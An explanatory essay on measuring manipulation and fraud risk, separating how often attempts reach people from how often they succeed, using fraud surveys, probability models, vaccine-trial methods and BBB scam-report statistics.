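# Separating exposure from susceptibility when measuring manipulation risk

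## Two quantities behind every manipulation statistic

Manipulation risk is the chance that people will come to believe or do something because another party has deceived them or bypassed their judgment. Scams, propaganda campaigns and conversations with persuasive AI systems all carry this risk. The number of people swayed in a year depends on exposure, which is how often attempts reach people, and on susceptibility, which is how often an attempt works once it reaches someone. Fraud statistics usually combine the two, while persuasion experiments usually fix exposure and measure only susceptibility. A reader who confuses these two kinds of figures can misjudge the size of a risk and then choose the wrong remedy.

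In several surveys, older people reported being victims of fraud or cybercrime less often than younger or middle-aged adults, although many people think them more vulnerable. In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults, *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025), 15% of respondents aged 65 and over had ever lost money to an online scam or attack, against 26% of those aged 18 to 29. Yet 84% of all respondents thought people aged 65 and over extremely or very likely to fall victim to one, and only 22% thought so of adults aged 30 and under. *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization* (DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues, 2018) cites a US government survey in which 14.3% of people aged 45 to 54 reported being victims of fraud in the past year, about double the rate among people over 65. *Cybercrime victimisation among older adults* (Havers,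 Tripathi and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern for cybercrime in England and Wales.

Psychologists had some grounds for the popular view, since laboratory studies find that memory, financial judgment and the ability to spot a liar tend to decline with age. But Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014), in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence*, pointed out that these findings do not show that fraud is more common among older people, who may have protections in everyday life that are missing in a laboratory. The laboratory work and the surveys may not conflict, because they measured different things. DeLiema and colleagues note that the laboratory studies inferred susceptibility from questionnaires and made-up advertisements, whereas the surveys counted people who said they had been cheated. Susceptibility is how easily a person is defrauded in a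 single encounter, but how often they are defrauded in a year also depends on how many swindlers reach them. A trusting person whom few swindlers reach can easily be defrauded less often than a wary person whom they reach every day.

Within months of turning 65, the psychologist Charness received a fake lottery check and a phone call from someone posing as Microsoft, and attributed both to mailing lists that sort people by age (*Are seniors more vulnerable to fraud?*, 2018). More fraudsters now had Charness's address, but Charness's judgment had presumably not changed much.

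Official fraud statistics have the same ambiguity. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that people in their 20s and 30s reported losing money to fraud at a rate 25% higher than people 40 and over. For most of the leading types of scam, according to the FTC's *Not what you think* (2019), the younger group "may be less likely to avoid them or may encounter them more often". The complaint data cannot show which. Pew's opinion question is also ambiguous, because the wording in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 168 April 2025 Internet Topline* (2025) is how likely each group "would fall victim". Someone might answer "very likely" while picturing older people receiving many scam calls, or an older person believing one.

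### The terms

An *attempt* is one try at deceiving or persuading someone, whether or not it reaches them. A *contact* occurs each time an attempt reaches a person, and *exposure* is the number of contacts a person or group receives in a given period. *Susceptibility* is the probability that a person does or believes what the attempt aims at after a contact of a stated kind. Researchers estimate a group's susceptibility with the *per-contact rate*, which is successes divided by contacts. The *victimization rate*, the share of a population that falls for an attempt at least once in a period, depends on both exposure and susceptibility.

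The words "of a stated kind" matter because it is hard to speak of a person's susceptibility without saying to what. For *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization. Of those who reported an online purchase scam, 47% had lost money, compared with 3% of those who reported a bogus tax demand. These people chose to file a report, so neither percentage would hold for the general public, but the gap between the two is wide.

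The same vocabulary covers persuasion, manipulation and fraud, each a subset of the one before. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behavior. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deliberately bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason, and deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Fraud is deception for gain, usually of money or personal data. A caller who threatens immediate arrest also comes close to coercion, which the paper keeps separate because it restricts a person's options by force. These distinctions affect what counts as a success. A fraud succeeds only if the victim ends up worse off, while a persuasion experiment usually counts any change in belief, whether a sound argument or a trick produced it.

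### The chain from attempt to harm

Between the sending of a message and an entry in a table of statistics lie several steps, and people drop out at each.

| Step | A phishing email (one that poses as a trusted sender to obtain personal data) | A chatbot that argues for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | A fraudster mails it | An operator puts the chatbot online |
| Received | It lands in an inbox | A person opens a chat |
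| Noticed | The owner of the inbox reads it | The person reads the argument |
| Engaged with | The reader clicks the link | The person writes back |
| Complied with | The reader types in a password | The person says they now agree |
| Money or belief lost | The fraudster empties the account | The person gives up an accurate belief |
| Reported | The victim tells the bank or the police | The person tells a researcher |

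Nearly every published rate divides the count at one of these steps by the count at another, or by the whole population. So the first thing to find out about a rate is its denominator.

Some data measure attempts, the first step in the chain. In *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?*, Simoiu, Zand and colleagues (2020) analyzed 1.2 billion emails that Gmail's automated classifiers had flagged as phishing or malware. They estimated that users over 65 faced 1.5 times the odds of attack that users aged 18 to 24 did. This estimate would be the same even if no user had opened any of the messages.

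The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has explained that Britain's national crime survey and police records count a phishing email as fraud only if the recipient responded, for instance by clicking on a link or ringing a number. Someone who deletes a thousand such emails adds nothing to the total. A separate ONS figure includes people who ignored the messages. Computer Weekly's *Fraudsters adapt phishing scams to exploit cost-of-living crisis* cites the ONS as finding that 3% of those who received a suspected phishing message replied or clicked. This rate is per recipient, so if the typical recipient had twenty such messages, the rate per message would be far below 3%.

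A large Chinese dataset in *Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization* shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Of roughly 36,200 participants, 21,221 had encountered a fraud and 1,284 had lost money. Those victims are 6% of the people who had encountered a fraud and 3.5% of all participants. Younger participants were more likely to have encountered a fraud, but among those who had, the victims were older on average than the people who escaped. Both differences were very small, with age explaining about 1% of the variation in exposure and less of the variation in who lost money. Still, this pattern would allow the popular view of older people and the survey results to both be true.

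In DeLiema and colleagues' survey of people who had reported scams, 47% never engaged with the scammer, 30% engaged but lost nothing, and 23% lost money. The scams therefore worked on 23% of all respondents, or 43% of those who engaged. Differences in who reports also distort the statistics. In the Pew survey, only 26% of those who had lost money told law enforcement. The share was 42% among people whose finances had suffered a great deal or a fair amount, but 16% among those who had felt little or no harm. Police files therefore understate the number of victims and overstate the typical loss. According to the FTC, older Americans were more likely than younger ones to report fraud in 2017, and their reports less often involved a loss. This could mean that they resist scams well, or that they are more willing to report scams that failed.

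### An invented example

Suppose each member of group A receives 50 scam contacts a year and has a 0.1% chance of falling for each one, while each member of group B receives 10 a year and has a 0.4% chance. Suppose too that these chances stay the same from one contact to the next.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per person per year | 50 | 10 |
| Susceptibility per contact | 0.1% | 0.4% |
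| Successful scams per 1,000 people | 50 | 40 |
| Victimization rate | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Victimization rate if everyone received 50 contacts | 4.9% | 18.2% |

The victimization rates are slightly below 5% and 4% because a few people fall for more than one scam and the rate counts them once. A survey of victims would correctly show that group A is worse affected. But members of group A are a quarter as susceptible as those of group B, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are more gullible.

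The bottom row is a practical concern because Group B's low rate depends on its low exposure, which can change quickly. Havers and colleagues raise this possibility about older people, who are spending more time online and, "if similarly exposed", might be disproportionately susceptible because of isolation or poor health. Whether they would be is an open question, and a victimization rate alone is not enough to settle it.

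### Who decides on the contact

The example assumes that contacts are independent of who receives them. In practice they rarely are, because offenders pick their targets and may pick the ones they expect to be easy. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* describes an experiment that used automated messages to bait online scammers, who preferred a fictitious older widow to younger personas. If offenders generally behave this way, exposure rises with *perceived* susceptibility, whether or not the perception is correct.

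People also choose some of their contacts, as when they open a message or start a chat. This is *chosen exposure*. The FINRA Foundation (2025), a US investor-education charity, studied 905 known fraud victims and found that those who opened junk mail, entered sweepstakes, answered unknown calls or talked to telemarketers had fallen for more kinds of fraud. These habits may have led to more fraud by bringing more contacts. They may also be a sign of susceptibility, since a person who enjoys sweepstakes may be readier to believe in a prize. A survey of victims alone cannot separate the two explanations.

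Exposure and susceptibility sometimes have different causes. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* summarizes telephone interviews with 2,000 people over 60 in Arizona and Florida. Men and better-educated people were targeted more often, while the traits associated with becoming a victim included being older and belonging to a minority. Low self-control and remote shopping were associated with both being targeted and becoming a victim.

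Experimenters get around the problem with *forced exposure*, a study design in which they assign participants to receive the message or conversation instead of letting them choose. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, required participants in their chatbot conditions to exchange at least five turns with the model, so the study can't show how many would have continued past the first turn by choice. Experimenters then measure the effect against a *baseline*, which is whatever the comparison group receives. In this case the baseline was a set of static information cards slanted toward one of the options, so the results show how much more the chatbot moved people than one-sided reading did. A comparison group that read nothing would have given a different number for the same chatbot.

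### Why the difference matters for action

Measures against exposure, such as spam filters, call blocking and caps on messages per account, stop attempts from arriving or limit how many a sender can make. Measures against susceptibility change what happens after an attempt arrives. They include warnings, training, and changes to the message or, with AI systems, to the model that writes it. Simoiu and colleagues make a similar distinction between fields of research. Studies of susceptibility mostly aim to improve education and warnings for all users, while their own study of targeting was meant to help find the users who need stronger account protection, which is too costly and inconvenient to impose on everyone.

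In the invented example, blocking half of group A's contacts would lower its victimization rate to about 2.5%, and so would training that halved the chance of success per contact. Anyone who watched only the victimization rate could not tell which had happened, and might credit a training program for a drop that occurred because scammers had moved on to other people.

Evidence on what lowers susceptibility needs the same care. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey of scam reporters, 9% of those who already knew of the scam lost money, compared with 34% of those who did not. This suggests that public warnings could help, but the best-known scams may also be the ones that rarely work on anybody, as with the bogus tax demands. Other people can also help prevent a loss after someone has engaged with a scammer. Of those who engaged, 20% said that a bank, shop or other organization had tried to step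 in, and about half of these lost nothing. Stopping a loss this way leaves the person as easy to fool as before, but it would look like lower susceptibility in a per-contact rate that counts only losses.

Lawmakers have often acted without this information. In *The Age of Fraud*, Toomey (2023) describes a wave of US laws that punish scams against older people more harshly, or let financial institutions monitor older clients' accounts and quickly freeze them. Toomey observes that legislators passed these laws without a thorough empirical understanding of whether older people fall victim more often. Even a firm answer would not settle which laws to pass. If older people lose money less often because fewer scams reach them, they may need protection before more scams do, but if they are harder to fool, there is less reason to give banks special powers over their accounts.

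## Models of repeated contact, and when the two quantities can be told apart

The arithmetic behind the invented example is short. Let p be a person's susceptibility to one contact. The person escapes that contact with probability 1 − p. If contacts are independent and p stays the same throughout, the person escapes all of n contacts with probability (1 − p)^n. The risk of falling for at least one is therefore

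1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 50 contacts and a susceptibility of 0.1%, this comes to 4.9%, the victimization rate of group A.

In reality some people receive more contacts than others. The usual model for events that arrive independently at a steady rate is the Poisson distribution, and its only parameter is the average number of events, λ. If contacts arrive this way and each succeeds with probability p, the successes also follow a Poisson distribution, with an average of λp. The chance of no successes is exp(−λp), so the risk of at least one is

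1 − exp(−λp).

For an average of 50 contacts at 0.1% each, this too gives 4.9%.

### Why a victimization rate is not enough

When risks are small, both formulas give a victimization rate roughly equal to the number of contacts times the susceptibility. Suppose a survey finds that 5% of people fell for a scam last year. That fits 5 contacts at about 1% each, 50 contacts at 0.1%, or 500 at 0.01%. A larger survey would measure the product more precisely, but even unlimited data of this kind would leave many pairs of values possible. Statisticians would say that the data identify only the product.

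Counting how often each person was a victim doesn't separate λ from p, because the number of successes also depends only on λp. Unusually rich data from four mail scams show the difficulty. The scams sold fake prizes and psychic readings between 1999 and 2018, and US postal inspectors seized their customer databases. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) reports that the databases contained 1.38 million victims, who had paid about nine times each on average. *Using Scammers' Data to Estimate the Impact and Importance of Preventing Repeat* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of victims responded more than once and 8.8% more than 20 times. If λp had been the same for every victim, an average of nine payments would leave well under 1% of them with a single payment, instead of 38%. So λp must have varied greatly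 between victims, though part of the variation may only mean that some stayed in the databases for longer.

The scammers' records cannot show which factor varied, because they list payments but not the letters that nobody answered. Someone who paid 30 times may have received 40 letters or a thousand. Older victims paid more often than younger ones, but as the National Institute of Justice points out, they may also have received more letters. The time between payments is just as hard to interpret. It averaged 201 days between the first payment and the second, but only 20 days between the later payments of people who paid more than 20 times. These victims may have become easier to fool, or the scammers may have written more often to people who kept paying. Some of the difference would appear even if neither happened, since people who pay at long intervals rarely reach 20 payments.

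Counting contacts makes it possible to tell exposure and susceptibility apart. *Multiple exposures, reinfection and risk of progression to active tuberculosis* used data from an outbreak in a largely Inuit village of 933 people, where investigators had recorded the number of infectious contacts for each of 149 newly infected people. With those counts, the study could estimate the risk of infection per contact. It also compared a model in which each contact carries an independent risk with one in which risk depends on passing a threshold number of contacts. The assumption of independence is just as questionable in fraud. In a romance scam, fifty friendly messages may build trust for one request for money, so it would make more sense to treat the whole courtship as a single contact than as fifty independent ones.

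### How vaccine researchers handle unmeasured exposure

Vaccine researchers have long faced the same problem, since a vaccinated person may stay healthy because the vaccine works or because nobody infectious came near. Rhodes, Halloran and Longini addressed it in 1996 with statistical models that treat exposure and susceptibility as separate components of risk. Researchers later studied how much they could learn from a trial when nobody has measured exposure, which is usually the case.

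Stensrud and Smith (2021), in *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown*, show that under two main assumptions, a vaccine's *relative* effect among exposed people equals its relative effect in the whole trial, which any trial reports. They count people as exposed if they meet the virus at least once during the trial. The first assumption is that the vaccine does not change who meets the virus, which is plausible in a blinded trial because participants do not know whether they received the vaccine or a placebo. The second is that nobody falls ill without meeting the virus. The risk of illness in each randomized group is then the share of people exposed times the risk among the exposed. The share exposed is the same in both groups, so it cancels when one group's risk is divided by the other's.

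Exposure does not cancel out of the *absolute* effect, which is the number of percentage points by which the vaccine lowers an exposed person's risk, so Stensrud and Smith could only put bounds on it. The same problem arises with fraud. Suppose that 4% of an unwarned group and 3% of a warned group lose money to a scam. The warning lowers the risk by a quarter among the people the scam reached. Their risk could fall by as little as 1 percentage point, if the scam reached everyone, or as much as 25, if it reached only 4% of people and fooled every unwarned person among them. A separate study of how many people the scam reached would determine the figure. If it reached 40%, the risk among those reached would be 10% without the warning and 7.5% with it, a difference of 2.5 points.

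*The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) describes a trial that shows how the assumptions can fail. The participants had recently mailed money to scammers, but postal inspectors had intercepted the envelopes. The researchers randomly assigned the return addresses to receive a warning letter, a series of "Be a Fraud Fighter" mailings, or only the returned envelope. Over the next four months, households that received the series had a 22% lower risk of paying a scammer again than those that received only the envelope. Nobody can pay a mail scam without receiving one, so the assumption that exposure is necessary holds. But scammers may write less often to people who stop paying. If so, the mailings also reduced exposure, and some of the 22% came from fewer letters rather than greater resistance to each letter. Participants also knew they had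 been warned, and a warned person might throw away more mail unopened or feel safe enough to open all of it.

Stensrud and Smith also separate the effect among people who would meet the virus in ordinary life from the effect if researchers exposed everyone, as they do in challenge trials, where volunteers are infected on purpose. These trials are the medical counterpart of forced exposure. The two effects can differ because the people who meet a virus in ordinary life are not a random sample. The people who open scam letters are not a random sample either. *Causal Vaccine Effects on Post-infection Outcomes in the Naturally Infected* (2026) shows when estimates of effects on outcomes after infection apply to the people who would naturally be exposed. In fraud, the equivalent outcome would be how much victims lose.

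### When some people are far more susceptible than others

So far p has been the same for everyone. Suppose instead that 10% of people fall for 5% of contacts, and the other 90% fall for 0.1%. The average susceptibility is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.59%, and an experiment that gave each participant one contact would estimate this average. The table shows what happens with more contacts.

| Contacts per person | Actual victimization rate | Rate if everyone's susceptibility were 0.59% | Susceptibility inferred from the actual rate |
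|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59% | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 0.50% |
| 50 | 13.6% | 25.6% | 0.29% |
| 200 | 26.3% | 69.4% | 0.15% |

After 50 contacts, 92% of the susceptible tenth have fallen for at least one, and further successes against those people add no new victims. Few of the other 90% of people have fallen for any. Applying the formula for identical people to the 13.6% gives a susceptibility of 0.29%, half the true average. Applying the same formula to the average from the one-contact experiment gives almost twice as many different victims as there are. As long as nobody's susceptibility changes, the average does give the correct total number of successes, counting repeats, which is 50 × 0.59%, or about 30 per 100 people.

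The same mixture distorts estimates of how well a protection works. If a warning halved everyone's susceptibility, the victimization rate after 50 contacts would fall from 13.6% to 9.4%, a reduction of 31% instead of 50%, because most of the highly susceptible people would still fall for something. *Estimability and interpretation of vaccine efficacy using frailty mixing models* (Halloran, Longini and Struchiner, 1996) used simulated vaccine studies and found that analysts who ignore differences in susceptibility or exposure generally underestimate how well a vaccine works. *Estimation of vaccine efficacy in a repeated measures study* showed that differences in exposure alone can bias an estimate based on each person's first illness, and proposed using repeated illnesses as well. In the fraud example, counting every successful fraud would recover the full 50%. The 31% is still correct for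 Stensrud and Smith's ratio, which concerns the risk over a whole trial for people exposed at least once, but it is not the effect per contact.

Protection can also be uneven. Lecture slides from a summer school on infectious-disease statistics, SISMID (2017), contrast an "all-or-none" vaccine, which protects some recipients against every exposure and does nothing for the others, with a "leaky" one, which lowers every recipient's chance of illness at each exposure. If people had a susceptibility of 5%, a test with one contact would fool 2.5% of them whether training had made half of them immune or halved the risk for all of them. After 50 contacts, the victimization rate would be 46% with the first kind of training and 72% with the second. A single-contact test therefore can't show which kind of training protects people better when attempts are frequent.

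### When contacts go to the susceptible

The table assumed that everyone receives the same number of contacts. If numbers differ, the expected number of successes per person is

E[np] = E[n]E[p] + Cov(n, p),

where E stands for the average over the population. The covariance, Cov(n, p), is positive when more susceptible people receive more contacts, and negative when they receive fewer. Groups A and B in the earlier example had a negative covariance. For a positive one, take the same mixed population and an average of 10 contacts per person, but let a fraudster direct 55 contacts to each member of the susceptible tenth and 5 to everyone else.

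| | 10 contacts to everyone | 55 to the susceptible tenth, 5 to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average contacts per person | 10 | 10 |
| Average susceptibility | 0.59% | 0.59% |
| Expected successes per person | 0.059 | 0.28 |
| Successes per contact | 0.59% | 2.8% |
| Victimization rate | 4.9% | 9.9% |

Targeting multiplies the successes by nearly five, though no one has become easier to fool and the fraudster has sent no more messages. The victimization rate only doubles, because many of the added successes involve people who were already victims. Dividing successes by contacts gives a per-contact rate of 2.8%. That is correct for the contacts that took place, but it is almost five times the average person's susceptibility, because people who are contacted more often count for more. Counting contacts and successes is enough to find the success rate of existing scams, but not to predict how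 often the same scams would succeed if they reached everyone equally.

### How fraudsters find the people most likely to respond

Fraudsters can produce this covariance without understanding anyone's psychology, by writing again to people who have paid before. An archived US Federal Trade Commission page, *Refund and Recovery Scams*, explains that fraudsters buy and sell "sucker lists" of people who have already lost money. Some buyers then offer to recover the loss for a fee. Military Consumer, a US government website, gives the same warning about these recovery scams. Being on such a list is evidence of past susceptibility, and it brings more contacts.

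Data brokers have done this on a much larger scale. According to the Justice Department's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*, the marketing company Epsilon admitted that one of its units sold data on more than 30 million consumers to fraudulent schemes between 2008 and 2017. Some of the data came from other fraudulent clients. A jury later convicted two of the unit's former managers. According to the department's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data*, trial evidence showed that they used Epsilon's algorithms and a database of 100 million households to predict who was most likely to respond to the frauds. Such a model sorts people by estimated susceptibility, and the client then sets exposure accordingly.

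Advertising systems can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Horwitz described internal Meta documents in the Reuters coverage collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The documents indicate that people who click on one scam ad tend to be shown more, because the system selects ads by interest. A Meta spokesman replied that the documents "present a selective view" of the company's approach to fraud. If the system works as the documents describe, a user's first click increases their later exposure to scam ads.

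Susceptible people may also select themselves. Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that fraudsters benefit from telling a story that many people recognize as a scam. On a website that catalogs such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence, and that work is wasted if the person later backs out. An absurd letter deters nearly everyone who would back out, and those who still answer are the most likely to pay.

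Herley quantifies the trade-off with a model in which a share d of the population is "viable", meaning they will pay if the fraudster pursues them. Each viable person pursued yields a net gain G, and pursuing anyone else costs C. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). Otherwise the fraudster has to be selective, and more so as d falls. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the fraudster can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time. When one person in 10 is viable, the fraudster profits most by pursuing 82% of viable people and 18% of the others. When one in 100 is viable, these shares fall to 34% and 1.3%. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24.

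The model also implies that if costs fell, a fraudster would pursue more people and succeed with a smaller share of them. Suppose one person in 100 is still viable, but the gain rises to 99 times the cost, as it might if a chatbot handled the correspondence. The fraudster's best strategy is again to pursue 82% of viable people and 18% of the others. The share of the population that the fraudster pursues rises from 1.6% to 19%, and the share that pays rises from 0.34% to 0.82%, but the success rate per person pursued falls from about 21% to 4%. Someone who tracked only the success rate would therefore think the public had become harder to fool, even though the number of victims had more than doubled.

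The choice of denominator matters for Herley's letters too. An implausible letter succeeds less often per email than a plausible one, but more often per reply. It is less certain that fraudsters choose implausible letters for this reason. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had data only on how common the letters are, not on how often they succeed. Most may come from beginners who copy an easy old format and rarely succeed, while a few better-written emails may bring in most of the money. This objection does not refute the cost model, but it weakens the claim that the letters are deliberately implausible. Settling the question would require data on replies and payments for different wordings.

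### Learning from earlier contacts

Contacts can also lower susceptibility. Herley expects anyone who has seen the Nigerian letter several times to recognize and ignore it. Similarly, in *Cryptosporidium Dose-Response Studies*, Teunis, Chappell and Okhuysen note that volunteers who already had high levels of antibodies against a waterborne parasite were less likely to become infected when they swallowed it.

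If susceptibility changes from one contact to the next, the risk of falling for at least one of n contacts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pₖ is the susceptibility at contact k. At a constant 1% per contact, 39% of people would fall for at least one of 50 contacts. If each contact instead lowered the chance at the next by a tenth, only 9.5% would. People who see many scams get practice at spotting them, so heavy exposure can go with low susceptibility.

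Unequal susceptibility can look like learning, however. In the mixed population, the success rate among people who have not yet fallen for anything drops from 0.59% at the first contact to 0.14% after 50. This happens because the most susceptible people have left the group, and nobody has learned anything. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to give a randomly chosen half of the participants some earlier contacts, and then give everyone the same later one. A lower success rate in the half with earlier contacts would show learning, provided that the comparison included everyone, even those who had fallen for an earlier contact.

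### What to observe and what to randomize

A researcher can estimate a relative effect without measuring exposure. Estimating the covariance of exposure and susceptibility requires the most data, because the researcher must measure both in the same people.

| Quantity | What researchers must observe or randomize |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Count all contacts in a period, including those that failed. Surveys can ask about them, if people remember. |
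| Success rate of existing attempts | Count contacts and successes among the same people. |
| Average susceptibility of a population | Give a contact of a stated kind to a random sample, whether or not its members would have met one anyway. |
| Differences in susceptibility | Give each person several contacts, or compare groups chosen in advance. |
| Relative effect of a protection on those whom attempts reach | Randomize the protection, and check that it does not change exposure. |
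| Absolute effect of a protection on those whom attempts reach | Randomize the protection, and also learn either the share of people reached or the success rate among unprotected people who were reached. |
| Covariance of exposure and susceptibility | Record each person's everyday contacts, then give everyone the same test contact. |
| Learning | Randomize the number of earlier contacts, then give everyone the same later one. |

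## Complaint records and scam reports

Complaint databases include failed attempts, which a list of victims leaves out. But a contact enters a database only if the person noticed it, recognized it as a scam and took the trouble to report it. The databases therefore miss messages that people delete unread and frauds that buyers never discover.

The Better Business Bureau (BBB) runs a public website for scam reports, BBB Scam Tracker, which published more than 146,000 reports from the United States and Canada in 2025. In a survey cited in BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report*, 31.2% of visitors had come to check whether they were facing a scam, and 41.3% of those said the site helped them avoid losing money.

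### The BBB Risk Index

BBB Institute, the organization's educational foundation, uses the reports to rank types of scam by a Risk Index:

Risk Index = "exposure" × "susceptibility" × (median loss ÷ overall median loss) × 1,000.

"Exposure" here is a scam type's share of all reports, and "susceptibility" is the share of that type's reports that include a loss. The index multiplies the two by the ratio of the type's median loss to the median for all scams, then by 1,000. The median loss excludes reports without a loss. In 2025, online purchase scams made up 28.4% of US consumer reports, and 89.3% of those reports included a loss. Their median loss was $68, against $93 for all scams, so their index was 0.284 × 0.893 × (68 ÷ 93) × 1,000, or about 185.

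| Scam type, US 2025 | "Exposure" | "Susceptibility" | Median loss | Risk Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment or cryptocurrency | 1.4% | 77.4% | $5,000 | 564.7 |
| Employment | 15.8% | 13.3% | $1,000 | 227.4 |
| Online purchase | 28.4% | 89.3% | $68 | 185.4 |
| Phishing | 18.2% | 6.6% | $325 | 41.8 |
| Advance-fee loan | 4.1% | 6.7% | $800 | 23.9 |
| Counterfeit product | 3.1% | 90.5% | $80 | 23.9 |

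The first two factors in the index partly cancel. "Exposure" is a scam type's share of all reports, and "susceptibility" is the share of that type's reports that involve a loss, so their product is the type's loss reports divided by all reports. That denominator is the same for every type, so the ranking within a year depends only on how many people reported a loss and how large the median loss was. Investment scams rank first because their median loss was $5,000, although more than twenty times as many people reported losing money to an online purchase. The index is therefore a rough guide to where reported losses are concentrated, which is useful for deciding which scams to warn about, but it doesn't combine separate measurements of exposure and susceptibility.

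BBB Institute acknowledges in a footnote that exposure "is limited by the nature of self-reporting", and that the share of people who report a scam may not match the share of the population that scammers targeted. The footnote does not mention susceptibility, which self-reporting distorts at least as much.

The same measures by age are as follows. The last column comes from BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Canada Risk Report*.

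| Age | Share of US reports | US reports with a loss | US median loss | Canadian reports with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 4.3% | 37.6% | $98 | 53.9% |
| 25–34 | 13.3% | 36.6% | $100 | 54.1% |
| 35–44 | 19.4% | 41.6% | $89 | 63.2% |
| 45–54 | 20.0% | 40.1% | $87 | 68.0% |
| 55–64 | 18.5% | 40.9% | $90 | 69.4% |
| 65 and over | 18.4% | 43.2% | $100 | 73.8% |

In 2024, people over 65 had the lowest share of US reports with a loss, so these figures do not establish that they are the most susceptible. People over 65 are unlikely to have gone from the hardest to fool to the easiest in a year, so a change in which scams they reported, or in who reported them, is a more plausible explanation. The Canadian figures rise more steadily with age, but they come from only 3,201 reports. The first column is a poor measure of exposure because the age bands differ in width and population, and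 some people gave no age.

### Why a share of reports is not a per-contact rate

Let p be the susceptibility to a certain kind of contact. Let a be the probability that someone who loses money reports it, and b the probability that someone who loses nothing reports the contact. The share of reports with a loss is then

s = pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b].

It equals p only if a and b are equal. In terms of odds, the relationship is simpler:

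s ÷ (1 − s) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (a ÷ b).

The odds that a report includes a loss equal the odds that a contact succeeds, multiplied by how many times as likely victims are to report as people who weren't fooled. The 6.6% loss rate among phishing reports fits a per-contact success rate of 0.1% if victims are about 70 times as likely to report, or 0.01% if they are about 700 times as likely. The reports alone aren't enough to tell which is closer.

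The ratio of a to b also differs greatly between scams. In Canada, 88.9% of reports about counterfeit products included a loss, compared with 20.1% of reports about phishing. Buyers usually discover that a product is counterfeit after paying for it, while people who see the advertisement and don't buy rarely find out. b is therefore close to zero, so nearly every report includes a loss even if the advertisement persuaded few viewers. Many people recognize a phishing message and can report it without having fallen for it.

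In the US data, 87.8% of reports about scams on social media included a loss, compared with 9.5% of reports about text messages. An unexpected text from a stranger is easier to recognize as suspicious than a fake shop on social media, which looks much like a real one. Reports about text messages grew from 9.8% of the total in 2024 to 14.9% in 2025. The overall share of reports with a loss fell from 44.4% to 39.8%, and the growth in text message reports would have lowered it even if nobody had become better at resisting scams.

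Advance-fee loan scams, in which a fraudster promises a loan and collects a fee for it, show how much "susceptibility", the share of reports that include a loss, can change. Between 2024 and 2025, it fell from 30.1% to 6.7% for these scams in the US, while their share of all reports rose from 1.7% to 4.1%. BBB Institute mentions thousands of reports about loans offered in the name of two supposed lenders, so the drop most likely reflects a mass campaign that many people saw through and reported. In Canada, 62.5% of reports about advance-fee loans included a loss. That is about nine times the 2025 US figure, a gap surely too large to be explained by differences in gullibility alone.

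### When reporting habits change

Suppose a website receives 10,000 reports in its first year. In the second year, scammers make the same number of contacts and the same people lose the same amounts, but an email provider adds a button that forwards phishing messages to the website. This brings in 5,000 more phishing reports, all from people who lost nothing. The overall median loss is $100 in both years.

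| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Phishing reports | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Phishing reports with a loss (median $300) | 200 | 200 |
| Phishing "exposure" | 20% | 46.7% |
| Phishing "susceptibility" | 10% | 2.9% |
| Phishing Risk Index | 60 | 40 |
| Online purchase reports | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Online purchase reports with a loss (median $70) | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Online purchase Risk Index | 189 | 126 |

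Phishing seems to have become more than twice as common and much less effective, though neither its frequency nor its effectiveness has changed. The index for online purchases also falls by a third, because BBB Institute's formula divides by the total number of reports, which now includes the new phishing reports. If people who lost money to phishing had instead become twice as likely to report it, the website would have received 10,200 reports, including 400 phishing reports with a loss. The phishing index would have risen to about 118, provided the overall median loss stayed the same.

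In October 2020, the FTC replaced its seven-step online complaint form with a two-step one. Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers' Voice*, compared complaints just before and just after the switch. Completed online complaints rose by 28% in the first month. The number of people visiting the complaint site did not rise, but more of those who started a complaint finished it. Complaints to other organizations did not jump at the same time, so a sudden wave of fraud is an unlikely explanation.

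The share of complaints with a loss did not change, although the largest increases were in complaints about telemarketing and impostors, which reach many people and take money from few. In the invented example, that share fell. Easier reporting can evidently bring in more victims as well as more people who lost nothing, so nobody could have predicted its effect on "susceptibility" from the number of new reports alone.

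### Who complains

Most fraud victims never appear in a government or Better Business Bureau (BBB) database. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases, most often to the seller or manufacturer. They complained to a BBB or a government agency in only 4.8% of cases, and to a government agency in less than 3%.

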